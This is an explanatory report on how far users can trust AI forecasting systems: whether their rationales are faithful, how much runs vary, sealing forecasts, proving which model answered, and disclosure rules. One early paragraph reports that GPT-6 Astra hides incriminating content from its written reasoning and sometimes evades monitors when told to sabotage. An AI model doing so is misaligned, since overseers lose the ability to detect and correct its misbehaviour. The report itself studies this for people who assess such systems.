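Asking for better explanations may not help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which changes to a text would change their own decisions. Larger models gave more faithful answers, but instructions that made the answers look more like human reasoning made them less faithful.

The newest models may be harder to check by reading their reasoning. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026), OpenAI reported that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, here mainly from the model's written reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

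OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that the model breaks safety and security rules less often overall than its predecessor. The findings suggest that a seller who wanted a system to hide part of its reasoning might find this easier than before, but they don't show that Astra gives false reasons for ordinary forecasts.

### Tests on a forecasting model

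In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model trained for forecasting. They gave it questions with several news articles, then removed one article at a time. In 460 cases, the removal changed the model's stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. A user who read the reasoning would have had no sign that the missing article mattered.

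The true rate of hidden influence could be lower than 23%. Each probability was an average of only three runs, so some of the five-point changes may have been due to chance. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which can miss a small but important change, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely".

The model disclosed the influence of false articles much more often. Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model accepted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions, mentioned the article but resisted it on 15%, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. The reasons it gave were therefore mostly faithful, even when the forecast relied on false evidence. A user might have caught the problem by opening the cited article, but probably not by only checking whether the reasoning made sense.

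Another experiment made a larger version of the model answer without writing any reasoning. It gave its usual answer to 67% of the main test questions, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. So the model had often largely settled on an answer before it wrote any reasons. Those reasons might still be the ones that led to the answer, since a model can take a fact into account before mentioning it. But the length of a rationale is little evidence of how much thought went into the forecast.

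Developers may be able to detect hidden influences by looking inside the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small program to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. When an article was added or removed, this estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, it did so 79% of the time. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that three other tools for reading models' internal activity didn't help predict how changes to the input would affect the models' behaviour. Customers usually can't run such tools on a commercial system.

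### A market price behind the forecast

A forecast may also rest on a prediction-market price that the rationale doesn't mention. Suppose a market gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, and a system forecasts 61% with a page of reasons about polls and fundraising. If the system mostly copied the price, the forecast may still be good, but the user may come to trust the system's reading of polls without good reason.

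Some systems improve on the market price they are given. On one set of questions, the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had a Brier score of 0.075 when given the market price, compared with 0.096 for the price alone (lower is better).

A tester can adapt the planted-hint method to measure how much a forecast depends on a market price. She could ask for the same forecast twice, with an invented market price of 40% in the search results the first time and 60% the second. If the system forecasts 50% and then 64%, each extra point on the price raised the forecast by 0.7 points. If the rationale discusses only polls both times, it leaves out the main influence on the forecast. A rationale that mentions the price may still not make clear how much the forecast depends on it, as with the professor's opinion in Young's study.

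Customers usually can't change what a system finds, but they can put an invented price in the question and compare the answer with one from a separate session. This is a weaker test, because a system may treat a price from the user differently from one it found itself. Developers can also block prediction-market websites, as *AIA Forecaster* does for the largest ones. Some prices could still reach the system through news articles that quote them.

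### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even faithful reasons protect a user only if she notices when they are bad. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that people rated implausible answers to common-sense questions as more plausible after reading supporting arguments written by language models. When correct answers had already seemed highly plausible, supporting arguments lowered their ratings.

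Showing people how a forecast works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who could see how the model worked were worse than the others at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggested that the extra information had overloaded the people who saw it.

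In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) studied about 230 people who reviewed sales forecasts for food products and could change them. One group saw only the forecast, a second also saw its components, and a third could also change the components. For example, one product's forecast of about 70 for Memorial Day 2016 consisted of a general sales level of 72, minus 28.4 for the time of year, minus 16.5 because it was a Monday, plus 43.1 for the holiday.

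| What people saw | Forecasts they changed | Final error compared with the original forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 7% larger |
| Forecast and components | 78% | 5% larger |
| Components they could change | 62% | 8% larger |

The differences in error were not statistically significant. The researchers paid people a bonus for improving on the model's forecasts, but people had no information that the model lacked, so most changes were likely to make the forecasts worse. Seeing the components made people change the forecasts less, but this doesn't show that it helped them recognise a bad one. Feddersen had planned to include a forecast that missed a recent change in sales, but dropped it after people in a trial run found the task overwhelming. People did improve one of the ordinary forecasts, which was visibly too low on the graph.

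In *Show me the evidence* (2026), by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 208 people decided whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click. One group saw only the verdict and how certain the system was, another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the system's uncertainty. The groups accepted wrong verdicts 36%, 39% and 32% of the time respectively. Explanations made no statistically significant difference to how often people followed the system.

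People who got explanations were less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57%, compared with 83% for those who got none). Some may have treated an explanation as a substitute for the evidence. Opening fewer documents did no measurable harm here, perhaps because most people still read at least one. Warren and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study in which people got links to outside websites and clicked on any source only 22% to 28% of the time.

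Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) showed this with people who worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard and checking the AI's answer without help took a lot of effort. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

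Much of the difference between these results comes from how hard it is to check the system's answer. Someone can trace a path through a maze with a finger, but can't easily tell whether a Monday should reduce sales by 16.5. When the evidence is one click away, people look at it with or without an explanation, so the explanation adds less. When checking is difficult, an explanation that doesn't make it easier mostly gives people more to read.

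A donor could use the same reasoning to decide how much of the forecast about colds to check. Suppose her time is worth $50 an hour and correcting a serious mistake is worth $1,000 to her. If an hour with Intercept's roadmap has a 10% chance of revealing such a mistake, the expected benefit is $100, twice what the hour costs. Reading all 212 sources might raise the chance to 20% and the expected benefit to $200, but it would cost $1,750 of her time.

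A seller could make this check easier by listing the few facts that matter most, quoting the passages that support them, and stating what the forecast would be if each fact were false. One entry for the invented chain of steps would be that the forecast rises from 7% to 13% if a single dose lasts all winter. The donor could then ask the system the question again with that assumption. If the forecast stayed at 7%, she would have good reason to doubt that the chain had produced it.

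## Reproducing a forecast and proving when it was made

A donor who read FutureSearch's 7% forecast in July 2026 might return to it in 2030 and wonder whether the system would still produce 7%. She might also wonder whether someone else using the same method would get a similar number, or whether the company has quietly changed its forecast since then.

A dated copy that nobody can alter would show whether the forecast had changed, even if the system no longer existed. Repeating the method requires a record of how the system reached its answer. Reproducing the exact number is the hardest of the three and matters mainly to investigators. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, a tester can remove one news article and know that any change in the forecast came from removing it.

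### Why a second run gives a different number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

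The same model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is. The rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

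Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a program for running language models. A company that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts slower ones, but one that rents a model from another developer can't make this change itself.

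Small differences matter more in a system that searches the web, because one changed word in a search can bring up different pages and change the searches that follow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI systems to fix software problems. The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted, and it varied even at temperature 0. Forecasting systems also work through long chains of searches and decisions, so their results may vary too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

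The web also changes. A rerun in 2030 would find pages written since 2026, so if the new forecast were 12%, the donor couldn't tell whether the prospects for nasal sprays had improved or the system had simply given a different answer.

Sometimes a rerun is impossible. Paleka and colleagues wanted their consistency tests to include a system that Danny Halawi and others published in 2024. It relied on a Google News service that was no longer available, and they couldn't get access to the alternative, so they left it out. A system can stop working like this even if its language model is still available. If the developer retires the model too, saved news articles won't be enough to rerun the system. Open-weight models are safer in this respect because anyone can keep a copy.

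### How much forecasts vary between runs

One way to estimate how much a system's forecasts vary between runs is to see how much averaging several runs improves its score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, averaging n runs should lower the score by

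σ² × (1 − 1/n).

If the original score came from single runs, then 0.9σ² = 0.00996 for ten runs, so σ is about 10.5 percentage points. This figure gives extra weight to the questions on which the runs differed most, so runs on a typical question probably differed by less. Averaging also removed 76% of the squared disagreement between forecasts for an event and for its opposite, which suggests most of this inconsistency was random.

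The formula also explains why a few runs are usually enough. Five runs remove 80% of the penalty from random variation, and 15 remove 93%. *AIA Forecaster* found this pattern in practice. The Brier score improved sharply from one run to five and modestly from five to 15.

Forecasts may vary less when the model gets the same information every time. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for three forecasts from each of 6,075 responses to a survey of finance chiefs. Differences between repeated forecasts from the same response made up about 4% of the variance, and differences between responses made up the rest. Since 4% of the variance corresponds to 20% of the standard deviation, a system whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions would, with the same share, have a standard deviation of 6 points between runs.

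Variation of this size could change a donor's decision. If runs on the question about colds have a standard deviation of 4 points, a system that gave 7% could easily have given 3% or 11%. A donor who would fund the project at 10% should therefore run the system several times and take the average, which would have a standard error of 1.8 points for five runs. She shouldn't pick the run she finds most convincing. A single run can beat the average by chance, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* points out, but nobody knows in advance which one will.

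The spread between runs gives only a minimum for a system's typical error. If single runs typically differ from their average by 4 points, they must typically be wrong by at least 4 points. They could be wrong by far more, because every run may rely on the same over-optimistic roadmap. Even a system with no spread, such as one that always answers 50%, can be wrong by a lot.

A developer can also hide the spread by using the same random choices in every run or, as with consistency checks, by returning saved answers. A customer would then see 7% every time, even if different random choices would have given 3%.

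### What to keep for a rerun

A developer who wants others to be able to repeat a forecast needs to save more than the number and a list of links:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, since a product name can cover several |
| Instructions | Every instruction the model received, including the full wording of the question |
| Documents | The full text of each page the system read, with the date it retrieved the page |
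| Settings | Temperature, output limits, and which tools the system could use and how often |
| Software | The code that ran the searches and calculations |
| Aggregation | The forecast from every run and the rule for combining them |

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which provides replayable tests for forecasting systems, shows how detailed the settings can be. For one experiment, it lists a temperature of 0.6, a limit of 32,768 output tokens, and a maximum of 80 rounds of tool use and 200 tool calls per forecast. A rerun with half as many searches might miss the page that changed the original forecast.

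The aggregation rule can affect a forecast more than any of the settings, yet it is easy to overlook. Suppose five runs give 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 27%. Their mean is 7%, their median is 2%, and averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 3.5%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* prefers log-odds averaging for ForecastBench questions, partly because it keeps forecasts further from 50% when the runs agree, but describes this preference as empirical. All three rules are defensible, so a developer who picks one after seeing the runs can choose among three forecasts.

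*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must show its calculation, which makes its forecasts easier to repeat. The system first uses a statistical model to find a base probability, then multiplies the odds by a number for each important fact the model leaves out. In an invented example about colds, the base probability might be 5%, or odds of 0.053. A promising trial of a nasal spray doubles the odds and weak public interest multiplies them by 0.7, which gives 0.074, or a probability of about 7%. If a second run gives 10%, a user can see which numbers changed.

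GPT-5.4's forecasts made by the same method differed because it drew on different data and different news. On questions about share prices, it used the same kind of statistical model 91.8% of the time, but it took the key input, how much the price tends to move, from different sources. Hopes for a ceasefire with Iran helped drive a market rally that affected questions resolving on April 22, 2026, but only about half of the forecasts for that date included the news as a factor.

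Showing the calculation didn't make the forecasts less accurate. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.1225 with this method and 0.1342 with ordinary searching and reasoning. Cao and colleagues still warn users not to treat the report as a guarantee that a forecast is reliable. In the example above, a user can check that 0.053 × 2 × 0.7 is 0.074, but not whether the trial should have doubled the odds.

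### Sealing a forecast

A company can prove that it made a forecast by a certain date without revealing the forecast at the time. It needs a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one character of the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work backwards from the string to the file or make a second file that gives the same string. The company then does the following:

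1. It writes the question, the forecast and a long secret random number in a file.
2. It publishes the file's hash somewhere that records the date and that it can't edit.
3. It later publishes the file itself.
4. Anyone who wants to check computes the hash of the file and compares it with the published one.

The random number is necessary because forecasts are easy to guess. If a file contained only a known question and a whole-number percentage, a rival could hash all 101 possible files and see which one matched.

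Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use this method in a forecasting contest. Each participant submits the hash of its forecasts before a deadline and reveals them afterwards, so nobody can copy a rival's forecasts or change their own. The hashes go on a blockchain, a public record that the organisers can't rewrite. (The leaderboard in their paper names well-known models, but its scores come from a simulation and are not evidence of how well those models forecast.)

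The date on a forecast is only as reliable as whoever records it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) notes that a dishonest server could accept a hash today and claim to have received it last month, and nobody could detect this from a single receipt. It therefore requires receipts from several independent servers, so that all of them would have to conspire to fake a date.

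FutureSearch could seal its forecast about colds now and open it in 2040, if somebody kept the file unchanged for 14 years. People could then score the forecast without worrying that the company had altered it. But a donor deciding in 2026 would learn nothing about whether 7% was right. If the company has no reason to keep a forecast secret, it can publish it on a site that keeps dated copies.

### Revealing only the winners

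A hash proves that a forecast existed, but not that it was the only one. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and a dishonest firm can hash each sequence in a separate file. Once the outcomes are known, it can reveal the file with every answer correct and never mention the others. Because the hash matches and the date is genuine, a customer would think the firm had achieved a result that a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting.

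If the firm seals 100 random sequences, there is a 66% chance that at least one will have nine or more correct answers, so it doesn't need to cover every possibility. Computing the hashes costs almost nothing, which makes this much cheaper than the trick with 32 trading accounts.

The remedy is a complete public list that the firm can't extend or shorten later. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) applies this to predictions of which research topics will become important. The forecaster makes exactly 20 choices on June 30 each year and fixes the rule for judging them in advance. According to the paper, a forecaster who could keep adding choices until one succeeded would prove nothing. The paper also compares the choices with others from the same pool of candidates, because even random choices would do well if most of the candidates succeeded.

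For probability forecasts, the firm should publish the list of questions, seal one answer to each, and later have to open every answer. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* recommends counting a refusal to reveal as a failure, as auditors do when a company can't produce a document they have selected. A forecast that stays sealed could get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. If a firm opened 90 of 100 forecasts and averaged 0.10 on them, the ten it withheld would raise its overall average to 0.19.

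Foresight Arena gives every participant the same questions, which prevents them from picking only easy ones. But anyone with an Ethereum address can register, and the limit of one submission per round applies to each registered name, so a developer could enter under many names and advertise only the best record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's description of the records as impossible to report selectively therefore holds for each registered name but not for the developer behind it. A contest can prevent this by checking who the entrants are and publishing all the entries from each company.

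An honest and complete list of forecasts also has to be long. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a system's advantage over the market requires about 350 resolved forecasts if its Brier score is 0.02 better, and about 1,400 if it is 0.01 better. They assume that the system's forecasts differ from the market price by 15 percentage points.

### Proving which model produced a forecast

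A seller might advertise the results of an expensive model and then answer customers' questions with a cheaper one. Sealing the forecasts wouldn't reveal the switch, because a seal shows only what a forecast was and when it existed.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use a cryptographic proof to show which model gave an answer. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. When the model answers a question, the developer can prove that a model with that hash gave that answer to that input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer has also proved the model's results on a test, a customer can confirm that her answer came from the tested model.

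These proofs required far too much computing for real forecasting systems when South and colleagues tested them. A proof for a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds to make and required a 219-gigabyte file, though checking it took only 2.69 seconds. Each token needs its own proof, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 32 days unless computers worked on many tokens at once. The computing required rises roughly in proportion to the number of calculations, and Qwen3-235B has nearly a million times as many parameters. Newer methods may be faster, but would have to be enormously faster to be practical for a model of that size.

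Sellers could reduce the cost by proving which model they used for only a few forecasts that customers choose to challenge. If a seller secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its forecasts, challenging 20 at random would have an 88% chance of exposing it.

Secure hardware is much cheaper. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs the model in a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter. The hardware then signs a statement linking the hash of the model to its input and output. In the paper's test, running a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. At those rates, a forecast that used 50,000 tokens would cost $2.90 instead of $0.06 and take seven and a half hours instead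 of four minutes.

Most of the extra cost came from having to use ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with the necessary security features to reduce the cost to about five times normal. Users would still have to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack some earlier designs. Running the model on hardware from several companies would reduce this risk but give thieves more chances to steal the model.

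Neither method guarantees that the seller used the model honestly. A proof can show that a model produced 7% after reading certain documents, but the seller may have left out documents that supported a different forecast. The seller could also run the model many times and keep only the result it liked. If runs average 7% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of 100 would typically be about 17%, and a proof for that run would still be valid. To prevent this, the seller has to commit in advance to the number of runs, the rule for combining them and how it will select documents.

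Even a seller who does all this may have a useless system. The developer of a program that always answers 50% could seal its forecasts, publish them all on time and prove which program made them. South and colleagues accept that proving a test result is only as useful as the test itself. These methods are still valuable for questions that resolve soon, because a buyer can then score a record knowing that nobody has edited it. Sealing forecasts is cheap enough that she can reasonably expect it from any seller. Paying several times as much for secure hardware makes sense mainly if she has reason to suspect that the seller is substituting a cheaper model.

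## Disclosure rules and outside validation

A seller can prove when it made a forecast without telling customers how the system works, who has tested it, or whether the seller has a financial stake in the outcome. Most companies that sell AI forecasts decide for themselves how much of this information to publish.

### What forecasting companies publish

Under the rules in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, the maker of each tournament bot must share its code or a description of how it works, and must let Metaculus inspect the code. The bot must also post its reasoning with every forecast.

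These rules leave entrants a lot of choice. The best open-source bot in the spring 2026 tournament, nostreambot, came 11th. It takes the median forecast of several leading models, and anyone can download and run it. The maker of the winning bot, GreeneiBot2, published only a description. According to the maker, the bot sends each question to several news and research services and combines the forecasts from several runs. Metaculus passed this on as the maker's own account and declined to endorse any of it as the reason the bot won.

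ForecastBench requires less disclosure. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, invites entries that use any method and doesn't require open code. Three entries from the company Torchcast led the preliminary leaderboard in July 2026. Torchcast told the Forecasting Research Institute that its proprietary system analyses each question, gathers evidence, generates several perspectives and produces a probability, using both its own models and commercial ones. That description would fit nearly every forecasting system. Cassi describes its system in more detail. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, filters the results by relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model study their reasoning before it produces a final forecast.

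Some entrants are anonymous. In July, one such entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, but visitors could see it only by turning on a setting that shows anonymous teams.

ForecastBench publishes every entry's forecasts one day after the deadline, so outsiders can score Torchcast's forecasts, or the anonymous team's, without knowing anything about either system. This is more useful to a buyer than a paragraph about how a system uses perspectives and evidence. Anonymity does make it easier to enter several systems and claim credit only for the best. CAGI, a contest in predicting the effects of genetic differences, addressed this problem well in 2012. Its *Anonymity Policy* let groups enter anonymously, but the organisers named the top performers, linked all anonymous entries from the same group, and required a detailed description of each method.

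FutureSearch (2026) publishes more than most sellers. Its evaluation page gives results on 2,386 resolved questions, which anyone can download, and a calibration chart. It also lists the company's standings in live contests, including weak ones such as 17th of 407 in a short Metaculus tournament. The page describes checks for leakage in Claude Opus 5, whose training data ran up to May 2026, about when the test questions begin. FutureSearch asked the model about five events from that month, including the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, and it got none right. The model's lead over other models was also no larger on the questions that resolved soonest after its cutoff. FutureSearch says it can't rule out an advantage from fresher general knowledge.

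FutureSearch keeps the internals of its production system secret, as it explains in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). It also built the benchmark, tested its rivals on it and calculated the scores. Yet a FutureSearch product page describes the system's accuracy as "independently measured" on an earlier edition of the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, shows the newer results in *BTF-3*, but takes them from FutureSearch's page, so matching scores on the two sites come from a single measurement. FutureSearch treats outside tournaments as the authoritative test, partly because a team can overfit a benchmark that it keeps using to improve its system.

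A buyer also needs to know which version produced the score. FutureSearch's best result, a score of 0.116 (lower is better), came from combining several runs, while Claude Opus 5 alone scored 0.120 with the same frozen web pages. The product defaults to high effort for a single forecast and low effort for many, so someone who orders 500 forecasts may get less accurate ones than those scored on the leaderboard.

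### Sellers that also trade

FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says in an interview in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the company has made hundreds of trades on prediction markets. In a guide for customers, FutureSearch also presents its forecasts as a way to trade profitably on Kalshi. Preseen, whose founder traded on Kalshi, now has pilot projects with some of the world's largest hedge funds, according to its investor Aditya Agarwal in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (2026).

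A company that trades on a question can profit from misleading its customers. Suppose it buys 10,000 contracts at 40 cents each, publishes a forecast of 60%, and sells when the price reaches 55 cents. It makes $1,500 regardless of how the question resolves or whether it believed the forecast. It could also trade before publishing an honest forecast, so that customers arrive after the price has moved, or keep its best forecasts for itself and sell the rest.

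None of this is evidence that FutureSearch or Preseen misleads anyone. Trading can make a company more careful, because a company that holds its contracts until the question resolves loses money if its forecast is wrong. FutureSearch lists its trades on its website, so customers can compare them with its forecasts. But customers need to know when they read a forecast whether the company holds a position, in which direction, and whether it may sell before the question resolves. US brokerages already have to disclose significant holdings in their research reports on companies, and forecasting companies could easily do the same.

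There is no obvious way to trade on the forecast about colds, although a company could own shares in a maker of nasal sprays. Relationships other than investments can matter as much. Schwarz says he has signed confidentiality agreements with several leading AI laboratories. These may be harmless, but a customer who asks FutureSearch how a particular laboratory will do next year would want to know whether he has an agreement with it.

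### The case for secrecy

Companies fear that rivals will copy them. Agarwal argues that Preseen's advantage comes partly from months of collecting unusual data, such as diplomatic flight patterns and enrolments at international schools. Competitors could use a full list of sources to find the same data. The list could also help people manipulate a forecast, since anyone who knows which websites a system reads can try to plant a false story there.

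Traders have the strongest reason for secrecy, because a strategy can stop working once others adopt it. Schwarz describes a hedge fund that traded on Bitcoin's volatility in the first 300 seconds after alarming news. If many funds reacted the same way, the price would adjust before any of them could profit. He thinks outsiders would probably never hear about it if a firm had found a way to make money from better forecasts.

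A company can have good reasons to hide its method, but a buyer doesn't need to know most of it. She mainly needs the complete record of forecasts, the conditions of the test, the version tested and the company's financial interests, none of which would let a rival rebuild the system. Delaying publication, as ForecastBench does by a day, can protect trading profits. If someone needs to see the code, the company can show it to an inspector in confidence, as Metaculus's rules require.

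Trading firms also vary in how much they will reveal. *AIA Forecaster*, a paper from an arm of the investment firm Bridgewater, describes how its system searches the news, reconciles conflicting forecasts and recalibrates the result. Outsiders can't tell what Bridgewater left out, but it evidently thought it could publish that much without giving away its advantage.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main disclosure rules to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, what could reduce that accuracy, and how to interpret its output. These instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, not to the people its forecasts concern. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number.

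The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for systems used for purposes the Act lists, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

A general forecasting service would usually fall outside both groups. The list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, but not forecasts of colds or oil prices. It also leaves out systems that only forecast who will win an election, though it includes those meant to influence how people vote. General forecasting software could still become high-risk if a bank used it to estimate whether a loan applicant would repay, and the bank could then take on the provider's duties.

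Even for most systems on the list, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance and requires no outside test of accuracy. Many customers will therefore receive an accuracy figure that only the provider has checked.

### The US rule on health software

A more detailed US health rule applied to developers of certified health software, which American hospitals and doctors have financial reasons to use. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that if the software came with a tool that predicted something about patients, the developer had to provide what officials called a model card. The card covered the tool's purpose, training data, accuracy and fairness, and any validation on outside data. Developers had to disclose whether such a validation had been done, but they didn't have to carry one out.

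The government introduced this duty in 2023, and it took effect at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. By the end of that year, the responsible office, ONC, had proposed to abolish it. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. One year was a short time to find out whether the cards helped, even if few doctors had used them. The American Hospital Association asked the office to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

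The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, and effective December 28, removed the model cards despite the objections, along with a requirement to manage the tools' risks. ONC had planned to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped 14, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Developers may still owe customers information under their contracts, federal rules on medical devices or anti-discrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. A large hospital can require the old model card in its next contract, but a small clinic may lack the bargaining power to do so.

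### Bank supervisors' guidance

US bank supervisors have long asked for testing as well as disclosure. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks that people independent of a model's developers and users should validate it by examining the reasoning behind it, monitoring its performance and comparing its forecasts with outcomes. The guidance also covered models that banks bought. If a vendor kept its method secret, the bank was to rely more on tests of the model's output.

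This approach would suit AI forecasts well, but supervisors don't apply it to them. In April 2026 they replaced the guidance with a revised version that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new version still covers a traditional statistical model of loan defaults, but not a language model that searches the web and forecasts the same defaults. Banks have to control the risks of such a system under their general procedures.

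### TRIPOD+AI

Researchers who publish a model that predicts patients' health have a voluntary reporting standard, TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues set out in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024). It is a checklist of 27 items and applies to both traditional statistics and machine learning. Researchers should report, among other things:

- where and when they collected the data, and which patients they included
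- how they defined the outcome and the predictors
- how they chose the sample size and handled missing data
- how they built the model, in enough detail for others to use it
- how accurate it was, with confidence intervals and results for different groups of patients
- whether others can get the protocol, data and code.

The checklist sets no minimum accuracy, so a paper can comply fully and still describe a useless model. The checklist is useful because it lets readers see what the researchers tested. For instance, readers learn little from a claim that a model predicts sepsis until they know how the researchers decided who had sepsis and when it began.

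Compliance with the 2015 version of TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, was poor. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, checked 152 studies and found that the typical study reported 39% of the required items. Only about 5% fully specified the model, and about 6% fully reported its performance.

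*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu et al., 2022) compared 15 sets of reporting guidelines with the documents that Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, gave customers about 12 of its models. The typical document contained 39% of the applicable items.

### The Epic sepsis model

One of Epic's models predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic built it from the records of about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model updates its risk score every 15 minutes using information such as vital signs and test results. Epic's documents list its AUC as 0.76 to 0.83, which means a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it about 80% of the time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the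 model before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers identified sepsis by standard clinical criteria and counted only the scores the model produced before sepsis began. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

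| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Its AUC was 0.63. Doctors had also noticed most of the 843 cases it caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

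Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Tuning could have changed the number of alerts, but a lack of tuning doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. The results came from a single hospital, and the model may have worked better elsewhere.

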